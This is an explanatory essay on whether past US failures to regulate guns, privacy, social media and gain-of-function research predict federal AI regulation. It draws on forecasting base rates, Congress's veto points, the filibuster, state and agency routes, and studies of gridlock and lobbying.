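# Do failures to regulate guns, privacy and social media predict what will happen with AI?

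## What is a base rate, and what has to happen for the US to regulate?

The United States regulates some harmful products closely and others hardly at all. Federal law has phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a federal agency can regulate what goes into cigarettes. But Congress has passed little gun control, no general privacy law, and only a few narrow rules for social media. People often use this record to predict whether the country will regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and they reach opposite conclusions depending on which cases they look at.

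Predicting AI regulation from past failures to regulate is a form of forecasting, and researchers have studied a fair amount about when forecasting works. The prediction also depends on how the US makes laws, because a proposal can have the support of most of the public and most of Congress and still not become law.

### Forecasting from past cases

Suppose a family asks a builder how long an extension to their house will take. The builder estimates three weeks for the foundations, five for the walls and roof, and four for the inside, or about three months in total. This is an *inside view*, a forecast based on the facts and causes of the particular case. A neighbour instead finds that eight of the last ten extensions on nearby streets took more than five months. Those ten extensions are a *reference class*, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. Eight in ten is the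 *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has occurred in that set. A forecast that starts from the base rate is an *outside view*. The neighbour's forecast will probably be more accurate than the builder's, even though the neighbour knows nothing about this builder or this house.

Most people forecast the way the builder does. Kahneman and Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Large construction projects are the best-documented case. In Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), costs exceed forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years of data. The errors are mostly underestimates, whereas errors from poor data alone would scatter around zero. Flyvbjerg, a planning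 researcher, attributes the pattern to a mixture of honest optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want their project funded.

Flyvbjerg also retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He said that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had all taken between seven and ten years, and he could think of no reason why this team should do better. He had known about those teams when he made his own guess, but hadn't used that knowledge until someone asked. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

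The method that Flyvbjerg draws from this has three steps:

1. Pick a reference class, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough that the cases really are comparable.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new case in that distribution.

There is some evidence that using base rates helps with political questions, even though no two cases look much alike. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned people in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments, sponsored by US intelligence agencies, to receive either no training or a short course in probabilistic reasoning. The course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, but it taught several things besides base rates, and the experiment could not separate their effects. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting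 the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a text classifier to detect when a forecaster's written reasoning used a comparison class (their term for a reference class), and found that the best forecasters did so more often. That is a correlation, and good forecasters have other good habits too. Karvetski and colleagues also warn that shrewd insight into an unusual decision maker will sometimes beat a comparison class that groups dissimilar cases.

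Two differences matter when applying these results to AI. The tournament questions ran for between a few weeks and a little over a year, while a forecast about regulation may cover a decade. And Flyvbjerg had hundreds of transport projects to count, while the argument about AI usually rests on a handful of cases that someone chose. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes with no precedent and that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. Still, people forecasting AI regulation can make the builder's error. Someone who follows one AI bill closely, knows its sponsors and can list the reasons this time is different is taking an inside view, and so is a lobbyist who is sure the bill will die.

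### What a federal bill has to get through

Congress consists of the House of Representatives, with 435 members, and the Senate, with 100. This description of the stages of lawmaking follows *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

A new bill normally goes first to a committee that specialises in its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider. The chair, who always belongs to the majority party, decides which ones get a hearing or a *markup*, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on. A chair who dislikes a bill can block it by leaving it off the agenda, so members don't have to cast a vote that an opponent could use against them at the next election.

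A bill that leaves committee then needs time on the floor. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide what comes up, and once they want a bill to pass, a simple majority can move it fairly quickly. In the Senate, a bare majority can't end debate on most matters, so a minority can hold up a bill indefinitely, a tactic called the *filibuster*. To stop one, at least 16 senators must sign a motion for *cloture* (an end to debate). The Senate votes on the motion two working days later, and it succeeds only if three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote, which takes only a simple majority. A bill often needs 60 votes twice, because senators can also filibuster the question of whether to take it up at all. As a result, 41 senators can keep the law as it is even if the other 59 want to change it.

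Next, both chambers have to pass the same bill word for word. Even if the House and Senate both want to regulate an industry, the bill can fail because they disagree on how, and each round of bargaining gives opponents another chance to block it. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Overrides are rare, so in practice Congress has to accommodate the president beforehand. All of this has to happen within a single two-year Congress, or the bill dies and its supporters have to start again.

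Supporters must win every one of these steps, so opponents can stop a bill by winning any one of them. For illustration, if a bill had a 70% chance of clearing each stage it reached (committee, the House, the 60-vote hurdle, agreement on one text, and the president's desk), its chance of becoming law would be 0.7^5, or about 17%. It would probably fail even though it was likely to clear each stage. Real bills do not face equal odds at each stage, and one with very broad support may pass all five easily.

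Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that large departures from the status quo become rarer as more actors must agree to a change and as their views grow further apart. Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* applies a similar idea to Congress. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his model as a sequence of moves. The legislator in the middle of the range of opinion proposes a bill or accepts current law. The senator whose vote decides whether a filibuster ends then lets the bill through or stops it, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress may try to override a veto. If the bill fails, current law stands.

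If we rank all 100 senators from most to least supportive of a regulation, the 51st provides a majority, but the 60th decides whether the bill gets a vote. If the president opposes the bill, the 67th decides whether it becomes law. The theory therefore predicts that *gridlock*, the failure to change the law on an issue that is on the agenda and has substantial support for change, is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the White House. It also explains why the bills that do pass tend to have large, bipartisan majorities.

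Krehbiel's account fits the period before the 1970s less well. Custom kept senators from filibustering often, so the 60-vote hurdle explains little about lawmaking in those years. Part of the tobacco story dates from then, which is one reason to be cautious about comparing it with a 2026 bill.

The filibuster is still in place. Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 elections and will hold 56 seats from January, as Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*, and they disagree about whether to change the rule. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 in the Senate. If every Democrat were keener on an AI bill than every Republican, the 60th vote would come from the fourth-keenest Republican and the 67th from the eleventh, though AI may not divide the parties that neatly. Mesa (2026) points out in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves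 Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that even without the filibuster, most Democratic bills would go to President Trump, who keeps his veto until January 2029.

The Senate can get around the 60-vote requirement, but not easily. Budget *reconciliation* bills need only a simple majority, but they must deal with spending and taxes and meet strict limits on their contents. A tax on computer chips might qualify, while a licensing system for AI models probably would not. A simple majority of senators could also weaken the filibuster by setting a new precedent, which is known as the nuclear option. A bipartisan proposal from October 2026 would let bills with support from both parties pass by simple majority, but adopting that change takes 67 votes.

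The obstacles to passing new laws protect whatever law already exists. For a new technology, that usually means few rules or none, which suits the industry. Once a strict rule is in place, the same obstacles make it hard to repeal.

### Rules that need no new act of Congress

Federal agencies, like Congress, can impose binding rules on companies. Congress often passes a law in general terms and leaves an agency to write the detailed requirements. The resulting regulations can carry the full force of law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). An agency doesn't need 60 Senate votes, but it does need a statute that already gives it authority over the matter, and it must follow procedures set by law and executive order. Companies can challenge the regulation in court, and a later administration can begin the process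 of undoing it. The agency route therefore works best where an existing law is broad enough to cover a new problem.

State legislatures pass their own laws, and few have anything like the Senate's 60-vote threshold. A state law applies only to what happens in or reaches that state. But a company that sells nationwide may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large state's law everywhere than to run several versions of its product. In that case, one legislature can set the rule for much of the country.

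Congress can override state regulation through *preemption*, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law the supreme law of the land. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) describes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains words that displace state law, and implied when the intent to displace it is implicit in what the federal law does. Courts find implied preemption, for instance, when a company could not obey both laws at once, or when the state law would frustrate the purpose of the federal one. In *Preemption*, the National Association of Attorneys General counts such disputes among the most important that state attorneys general litigate.

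A federal law can weaken regulation by preempting state laws. If a weak federal statute displaces ten strong state laws, companies have fewer obligations than before. An industry facing a growing number of state laws may therefore start seeking the 60 Senate votes needed to pass a federal one, while people who want stronger regulation may try to block it.

Lawsuits are the remaining route. People harmed by a product can sue its maker, as can state attorneys general, and a judgment or settlement can require the company to change its practices as well as pay. Some laws include a *private right of action*, a provision that lets individuals, and not only the government, sue over violations. It makes every affected person a possible plaintiff and gives law firms a reason to look for them, so enforcement doesn't depend only on an agency or attorney general having the staff and the will to bring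 cases. Companies therefore fight hard over this clause, sometimes harder than over the duties it enforces.

### How to score a case

A base rate needs countable outcomes, and "the US regulated it" is too vague to count. Guns, privacy, social media, ozone-depleting chemicals and tobacco can be compared on three measures.

The first question is whether the US adopted a binding rule, meaning a legal requirement that companies or people change their conduct, with a penalty for breach. Voluntary pledges, hearings and bills that passed only one chamber do not count. A binding rule can still be narrow, so it also matters how much of the original problem it covers.

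The second is how long the rule took, counting from the first strong evidence of harm or the first serious federal proposal. The choice of starting point can change the answer by years. Where there is still no rule, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum, and leaving such cases out makes the system look faster than it is. Among the teams the curriculum expert remembered, an average over those that finished would have been between seven and ten years, but it would have left out the 40 percent that never finished.

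The third is whether Congress, an agency, a state or a court made the rule. Even if Congress passes no AI law, the other three could still regulate AI heavily, and people who cite the record do not always make clear whether they are predicting no law from Congress or little regulation from any source.

Each score also depends on when the case is judged. In 1995, three decades after the Surgeon General's 1964 report tied smoking to lung cancer, tobacco would have counted as a failure because the Food and Drug Administration still didn't regulate cigarettes. Congress gave the agency that power in 2009, so by 2010 tobacco would have counted as a success. The scores for guns, privacy and social media are as of December 2026, because the record ends there.

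## How does the argument from past failures to AI run, and who disputes it?

The pessimistic argument has a simple form:

1. Governments failed to control some danger even though they had a strong reason to act.
2. Controlling AI is harder than controlling that danger.
3. A government that fails at an easier task will probably fail at a harder one.
4. So governments will probably fail to control AI.

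In US politics, the argument usually cites failures to regulate guns, privacy or social media. The best-known version among people who work on AI risk cites pandemics. In October 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a post called *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. A *warning shot* is a disaster that shows how dangerous a technology is but leaves time to respond. Some people expect governments to neglect AI at first but hope that a warning shot would prompt them to act. Soares replied that COVID-19 had already tested that hope.

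### The argument from COVID

Soares's test case was *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it deadlier or better at spreading, often to learn how it might evolve. In early 2021 he was urging people in the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI risk, to press governments on biological dangers as practice for AI. He told them that if the world could not ban this research after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people, it would not coordinate on AI either. By late 2022 governments were still funding the research, and he thought their efforts had achieved approximately nothing.

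Soares considered gain-of-function research a much easier problem than AI. Governments often fund the research themselves, and in his view it had little support beyond a handful of researchers who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He had some sympathy for the reply that the people giving governments good advice were young and would have more influence in 20 years, but he asked why anyone expected them to be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

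John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made the same comparison in response to a suggestion that an AI organisation could demonstrate alarming capabilities and so persuade the world's governments to stop dangerous AI together. He asked how exactly that would happen in a world that had not even banned gain-of-function research. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, said a good answer would have to explain why governments were funding this research and also predict that the same governments would respond helpfully to AI.

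### How much can one case show?

The most common reply is that COVID is a single example. A simple calculation shows how much one example can change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster considers two views of the US government equally likely. In the optimistic view, it adopts strong rules after 60% of clear warnings, and in the pessimistic view, after 20%. The forecaster would then put the chance of strong rules after the next warning at 40%. If the government fails to act once, the pessimistic view becomes twice as likely as the optimistic one, because it gives failure an 80% chance rather than 40%. The forecast falls to 33%. Five failures in a row would lower it to 21% if the cases were unrelated.

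Soares draws more from one case, the failure to restrict gain-of-function research after COVID, because he thinks it was an easier problem than AI. Suppose the chance of restriction was 90% if optimists are right about governments and 30% if pessimists are right. The failure is then seven times as likely if the pessimists are right, and the forecast for AI drops from 40% to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. How much the COVID case should count depends on how confident we are that it was the easier problem.

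Byrnes took the single-example reply seriously. He wrote that if government responses depend mostly on who holds power at the time, we should gather more cases into a reference class and get a base rate. He also asked which interventions improve the odds, and why nobody could try them on gain-of-function research first.

Most of the people who answered Soares offered counterexamples. They argued that governments are large and uneven, and can be bad at one task but good at another that looks harder. They mentioned the Y2K computer bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the US programme that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. One commenter argued that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because states want nuclear weapons far more than they want altered viruses. Another answered that the US and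 the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb, and had the leverage to do it. A third recalled a rule of thumb that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them, which suggests AI would be hard to ban. The counterexamples show that success doesn't depend only on how hard a task is. But people picked them because they were successes, just as Soares picked a failure, so neither side's examples show how often governments succeed.

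It is also somewhat unclear whether advocates really tried to win a ban on research after COVID. When readers asked what advocates had tried, the main concrete example was $30 billion in pandemic preparedness money, which was dropped from a large spending bill in Congress. That budget fight is weak evidence about a ban on research. One British reader said that influencing pandemic policy had been easy.

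### Reasons to think AI is different

Another reply is that the US had already begun to treat AI differently. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models, which cost US chip companies sales. One commenter called this a massive and unprecedented step with no equivalent for gain-of-function research, and thought it should settle the matter. The controls show that the US government will impose costs on an industry when it sees a threat to national security. But they restrict what a rival country can buy, and a government can do that without regulating how its own companies develop AI.

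A related suggestion was that governments don't see gain-of-function research as a threat to themselves as institutions. COVID was terrible for people, but if anything it left states with more power over their citizens. AI might threaten the state itself, so on this view governments will certainly react, though it is much harder to predict whether their reaction will help.

The optimists cite nuclear power as a rival precedent. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. No deaths have been conclusively linked to the accident, but *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post written in answer to the COVID argument, argues that it led to regulation so strict that new plants stopped making economic sense. The post argues that COVID was different because most people see a pandemic as a natural event made worse by dull institutional failures, whereas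 they can blame a meltdown on the company that runs the plant. If a large technology company's AI killed millions of people, the post predicts, the public would know whom to be angry with, and politicians would compete to condemn the company.

Readers of the post found several other differences between nuclear regulation and pandemic preparedness. The US can prevent meltdowns on its own soil without other countries' help, but it can't stop a pandemic that begins elsewhere. Nuclear rules hold back future growth, which voters hardly notice, while preparing for pandemics costs public money now. The anti-nuclear movement was also far larger than any lobby for pandemic preparedness.

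The most damaging objection is that blame for an AI disaster might be hard to pin down. One reader imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with some experts blaming an AI that broke into the control systems and others blaming human hackers or terrorists. In this scenario, the evidence points to AI only a year later, when the story is no longer news. COVID may be an example, since nobody has settled whether it came from a laboratory. Three Mile Island is therefore a good guide only to AI accidents with an obvious culprit.

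### What would count as failure?

Some critics accused Soares of expecting governments to be rational and then despairing when they weren't. His defenders answered that he thinks controlling advanced AI is harder than anything a government has ever done, including the best government work on nuclear weapons or terrorism. To rely on governments, he would want a sign that advocates can get at least one of them to do better than any government in history. COVID was a rare chance to see such a sign, and none appeared.

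This position is stronger than the simple argument from COVID, but it relies much less on the historical record. If AI is a harder problem than any solved before, past successes don't count against the argument, and another failure adds little to it. The conclusion then rests on an inside view, a technical judgement about how hard AI is to control, which critics who think the problem is easier have no reason to accept.

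Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, thinks by contrast that governments generally regulate frightening new technologies by default, though not always thoughtfully. He found it odd that people with libertarian instincts, which he broadly shares, expected so little regulation of AI, because they usually complain that governments regulate too much. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, on the historical record of excessive caution about new technology. But like Soares, Barnett didn't count cases. Nuclear power fits his expectation and social media doesn't, so his view also depends on which technologies are compared with AI.

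Barnett and Soares may disagree less than they seem to. Barnett expects regulation of some kind, while Soares expects that governments won't do what is needed to prevent a catastrophe, so they could both be right. The writer who cited Three Mile Island expected harsh rules after an AI disaster but still didn't expect civilisation to solve the underlying technical problem. One of that writer's readers worried that Congress would write rules that made sense to Congress and accidentally outlaw some of the best safety strategies. A base rate of binding rules can test Barnett's claim, but it is much weaker evidence about Soares's, because a country can adopt many binding rules that miss the main danger.

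### What happened to gain-of-function research

In 2022, a reader asked Soares whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change his view. A restriction came only on May 5, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). Trump accused the Biden administration of lax oversight and wrote that COVID-19 had revealed the risk. He told officials to draft guidance for immediately ending federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight, and for suspending such federally funded work at home. They had 120 days to write a permanent policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years.

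The order also displaced a Biden-era policy on oversight of such research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the policy was due to take effect the next day, and universities had already prepared for it. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that a previous federal review panel had looked at only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged.

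The permanent policy came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that might fall into that category first needs a recommendation from an independent review body. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, called it the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept flagged projects on hold until the agency's own detailed requirements were ready. Agencies had until mid-November to publish their requirements.

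Not everyone thinks the change is an improvement. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued that the country should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

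If success means a legal requirement with a penalty, this is a partial success. The policy binds anyone who takes federal money, but private laboratories that take none are only encouraged to follow it. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take further legislation. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, except for a programme that covers listed dangerous agents and toxins. The screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone build a pathogen, has a similar gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that Congress would have to extend the rules to people without federal grants. A future president could also revoke the executive order.

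Soares was roughly right about 2022, but the case is no longer an outright failure. The response came five years after the pandemic began, under a different administration, so anyone who still cites the case as proof that a warning shot changes nothing is relying on outdated evidence.

The US order on gain-of-function research is weaker evidence about AI, because the government was paying for the research and Trump could attach conditions to the money without asking Congress for a new law. Private investors pay for most frontier AI development, so withdrawing federal grants would barely slow it. Public funding was one of the reasons Soares gave for calling gain-of-function research the easy case. Soares also asked for coordination between countries, which has hardly begun. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of gain-of-function research, noted that Europe, Canada, Japan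 and Australia had not followed the US order.

Wain-Hobson's *Caring, the problem within* dates the dispute over experiments that make viruses more transmissible to 2011, when a Dutch scientist announced that he had made a bird flu virus transmissible between mammals. By Wain-Hobson's count, controls took 13 years and came in an order from "a most unexpected quarter". He welcomed the order but still expects little control of AI, because AI has so much money behind it and the Trump administration favours it. So his pessimism about AI doesn't depend on governments having failed to control virus research.

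### Prediction and warning

People who cite privacy and social media usually leave out the claim that AI is harder. They argue that the same Congress is dealing with the same kind of industry and will behave the same way. The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* (2025) describes a cycle with four phases:

1. The federal government identifies a problem with a technology.
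2. Congress holds hearings, and the bills stall in committee.
3. The European Union or the United Kingdom passes comprehensive rules.
4. California and other states write their own.

The Center, a Washington advocacy group, finds this cycle in privacy, social media, competition policy and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike), and thinks AI is on the same path. The net neutrality example fits poorly because federal rules already existed, and a federal agency repealed them in 2018 before California stepped in. States also don't always complete the cycle. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Even so, if the pattern holds, Congress will stall and companies will still face state rules.

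The security researcher Bruce Schneier's 2024 essay *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* identifies five harmful features of social media that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, viral spread, the difficulty of switching to a competitor, and monopoly. Schneier argues that the biggest mistake with social media was leaving it unregulated, and that large technology firms use their wealth to block any law that would limit their power. But Schneier concludes that with AI "it's not too late".

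Schneier's argument is a warning rather than a prediction. He is trying to make regulation more likely, which assumes that the outcome is still open, whereas someone who predicts that AI will go the way of social media is claiming that regulation is unlikely. If Congress passed a strong AI law in 2028, the prediction would have been wrong, but Schneier could fairly say that his warning had helped. The Center for AI Policy does some of both. It describes the cycle as predictable, then urges Congress to break it.

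A warning and a prediction also need different evidence. A warning can rest on one case, as long as what went wrong there could go wrong again. If lobbying blocked social media laws, AI companies can lobby too, and that is worth knowing even if other industries have often lost. A prediction depends on how often they lost, so it has to include the cases in which Congress or an agency overcame the opposition. People who want action have little reason to write about those cases, so a reader who learns the history of regulation mainly from their essays will underestimate how often regulation succeeds.

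## How often does Congress act, and what makes action likely?

The simplest way to measure how often Congress acts is to count bills, and few of them become law. In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), members introduced 19,315 measures and 275 became law, or 1.4%, according to *US Congress Legislature*, a record kept by the legislation-tracking service LegiScan. On a broad definition of AI bills, members proposed 365 and four passed, a slightly lower rate of 1.1%.

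Figures like 1.1% depend heavily on what people count, so they are uncertain base rates for AI regulation. Rogers (2025) put the 118th Congress's success rate at 3.3% by counting 636 measures as passed, more than twice the number that became law. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI-related bills from the same Congress, fewer than half of the 365.

A bigger problem is that the share of bills enacted understates how often serious proposals succeed. Members introduce many bills to state a position, with little hope of passing them. One bill in the current Congress would terminate the Department of Education, and another would abolish the Internal Revenue Service. Supporters of a serious proposal often introduce it in both chambers, and again in the next Congress if it fails, so one idea may appear as six bills. If Congress enacts one of the six,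 the success rate per bill is 17%, even though the supporters got what they wanted.

Congress also passes many proposals inside larger bills. The E-BRIDGE Act, a bill about rural internet grants, never became law on its own, but Congress put much of its text into a water projects act that the president signed in January 2025. Anyone counting bills would record it as a failure. The number of separate laws fell from 504 in 2003–04 to 274 in 2023–24, according to Legis1, a site that tracks Congress. But *Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee, 2026) finds that Congress enacts at least as much legislation by volume as it did in the 1980s and 1990s, so it seems to be passing fewer and longer laws.

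### Counting issues instead of bills

Calculating a rate per issue requires a list of issues, and no official list exists. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, built one from the reports that lobbying organisations must file by law. They drew organisations at random from these reports, giving those that lobbied most the best chance of selection. They then asked a staff lobbyist at each organisation which federal issue he or she had worked on most recently. Asking for the latest issue kept lobbyists from choosing their most famous fights. The answers produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from permanent trade relations with China to the rates that a government health programme paid social workers in nursing homes.

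The researchers followed each issue for four years. After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had changed on 40 (41%), modestly on 13 and significantly on 27 (28%). Policy usually stayed the same, but most of the changes that did occur were significant. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this pattern to friction. They argue that so much has to go right before Congress takes up an issue that, once it does, it has little reason to settle for a minor adjustment.

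Issues became less likely to move over time. In the first two years 30 of 98 issues moved, or 31%, but in the next two only ten of the remaining 68 did, or 15%. If that 15% had held for each later two-year period, about half of the issues would have moved after six years and 63% after ten. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly suggested in its review of the book that the success rate might have topped 50% over a longer period. But the two-year rate could also keep falling, because the issues that are easiest to settle go first. Baumgartner and colleagues expected many of the stuck proposals to fail.

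These figures cover every kind of policy change, including the repeal of the estate tax, so only some of the 27 significant changes were new rules for business. Proposals to change the government's regulatory authority advanced about as often as the rest, which suggests that regulation was no harder to pass than other policy. The sample probably includes too few issues that only courts or agencies handled, because the researchers interviewed lobbyists who worked mainly on Congress.

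### Does public support make a difference?

People often expect a law to pass when polls show support for it. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this connection in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed policy change, and found that 588 of the changes (33%) happened within four years. For each question, they also estimated the views of people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and recorded which side the major interest groups took.

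On their own, the views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well. But when Gilens and Page put them into one statistical model with the views of affluent people and interest groups, the estimated effect of middle-income opinion fell from 0.64 to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent opinion and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. Several newspapers reported that the US was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their result.

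Bashir (2015), a political scientist then at Princeton, found several weaknesses in the analysis. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. The correlation between their views was 0.78 even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, which made it hard to separate the two groups' influence. Bashir simulated data in which middle-income opinion had a true effect of about 0.4, more than half that of affluent opinion. In over 20% of the trials, the same method estimated the middle-income effect as essentially zero. The full model also explained less than 10% of the variation in outcomes, and some of the 1,779 questions covered the same issue. At least nine concerned the North American Free Trade Agreement.

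Bashir also found that on the 185 questions where the two income groups took opposite sides, middle-income people got the outcome they wanted 47% of the time. This is weaker evidence of their influence than it looks, because they preferred the status quo more often than the affluent did, and policy usually stays the same anyway.

Adoption rates are more useful for forecasting than either side's estimate of influence. Changes favoured by at least 80% of middle-income people happened 47% of the time, and those favoured by at least 80% of affluent people happened 52% of the time. Changes that neither group favoured still happened 23% of the time. Very strong public support therefore roughly doubles a proposal's chances, but only to about even.

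### Is gridlock getting worse?

Political scientists used to compare Congresses by counting landmark laws, which didn't measure how much each Congress left undone. *Polarized We Govern?* (Binder, 2014) instead calculates a gridlock score, the share of salient issues on which Congress and the president had not acted by the end of each two-year Congress. For every Congress since 1947, Binder listed the legislative issues that the New York Times raised in its unsigned editorials and treated an issue as salient if the Times wrote about it at least four times.

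Gridlock has risen over the long run, though unevenly. It was 34% in 2001–02, 60% in 2003–04 and 71% in 2011–12, tying 1999–2000 for the highest level since the war. Binder thinks even 71% is too low, because it counts stopgaps as successes, such as a two-year highway bill that replaced the usual six-year one. Gridlock rose when the parties moved further apart and when the House and Senate disagreed more. Whether one party controlled both Congress and the White House had only a weak effect, consistent with Krehbiel's theory.

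Binder's measure relies on the judgement of one newspaper's editors and ends in 2012. Curry and Lee provide a more recent and more optimistic count. They collected the priorities that majority-party leaders announced at the start of each Congress from 1985 to 2024, in opening speeches and by reserving low bill numbers for important bills. Of 312 priorities, 152 led to a new law. The majority got what it wanted over the minority's strong opposition in only 14% of these successes. In more than half of the successes, it began with a partisan bill and dropped the contentious parts to win votes from the other side.

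The table sets the different rates side by side.

| What the researchers counted | Period | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All measures introduced in Congress (LegiScan) | 2023–24 | 1.4% |
| Proposed changes in opinion surveys (Bashir, from Gilens and Page's data) | 1981–2002 | 33% within four years |
| Issues that lobbyists were working on (Baumgartner and colleagues) | from 1999–2002 | 41% within four years |
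| Salient issues in newspaper editorials (Binder) | 2001–02 and 2011–12 | 66% and 29% within two years |
| Priorities of majority-party leaders (Curry and Lee) | 1985–2024 | 49% within two years |

An issue seriously on the agenda therefore has roughly a 30 to 50% chance of some federal action within two to four years, far above the 1% that a count of bills suggests. The chance of a strong, binding rule must be lower, because all the issue-level counts include weak compromises and changes that loosened regulation.

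### Why small groups out-organise large ones

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard explanation of why some widely popular rules fail. Suppose a rule would cost each of five firms $200 million a year and save each of 200 million people $10 a year. The public would gain $2 billion and the industry would lose $1 billion, so the rule looks worthwhile. But a firm that spends $10 million on lobbying to cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points saves an expected $20 million in the first year alone. A member of the public who gives $10 to the campaign for the rule spends a full year's benefit and barely changes the odds. It makes more sense to let other people pay, and if most people reason this way, the campaign has no money.

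Each of the five firms could also leave the lobbying to the others, but each has so much at stake that lobbying may be worth the money even if the others do nothing, and five firms can easily check who is contributing. The public in the example faces a *diffuse harm*, one spread so thinly over many people that few have a strong reason to organise against it.

Evidence from lobbying only partly supports Olson. Baumgartner and colleagues found that money, membership and reputation were all weak predictors of who won. Business won nine and lost seven of 16 disputes with coalitions that included citizen groups. Rich organisations usually faced opponents with similar resources, and only 19 issues had a large imbalance. Money was more useful for blocking change than for achieving it. Defenders of the status quo with a large advantage won six times out of seven, while challengers with a similar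 advantage got some change in five cases out of 12.

But the sample included only issues that an organisation was already lobbying on, so it would miss diffuse harms that nobody had organised around, which are the harms Olson's theory is about. Baumgartner and colleagues add that existing policy reflects the advantages wealthy groups won in earlier rounds of policymaking, so these groups often have nothing left to ask for. With a new technology, there may have been no earlier round, and the industry only has to keep things as they are.

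James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, extended Olson's idea by asking who a policy burdens as well as who it benefits. The burdens and benefits can each fall on a small group or the general public, which gives four types of politics. The examples in the table come from a teaching handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics, e.g. telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics, e.g. closing tax loopholes |
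| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics, e.g. river and harbour projects | Majoritarian politics, e.g. welfare increases |

Policies are easiest to win in client politics. A harbour town, for example, will fight for its dredging money, and few taxpayers will notice the cost. In interest-group politics, two organised sides fight, as when phone companies and cable companies want different rules. In majoritarian politics, neither side has much reason to organise, so the outcome depends on broad public opinion.

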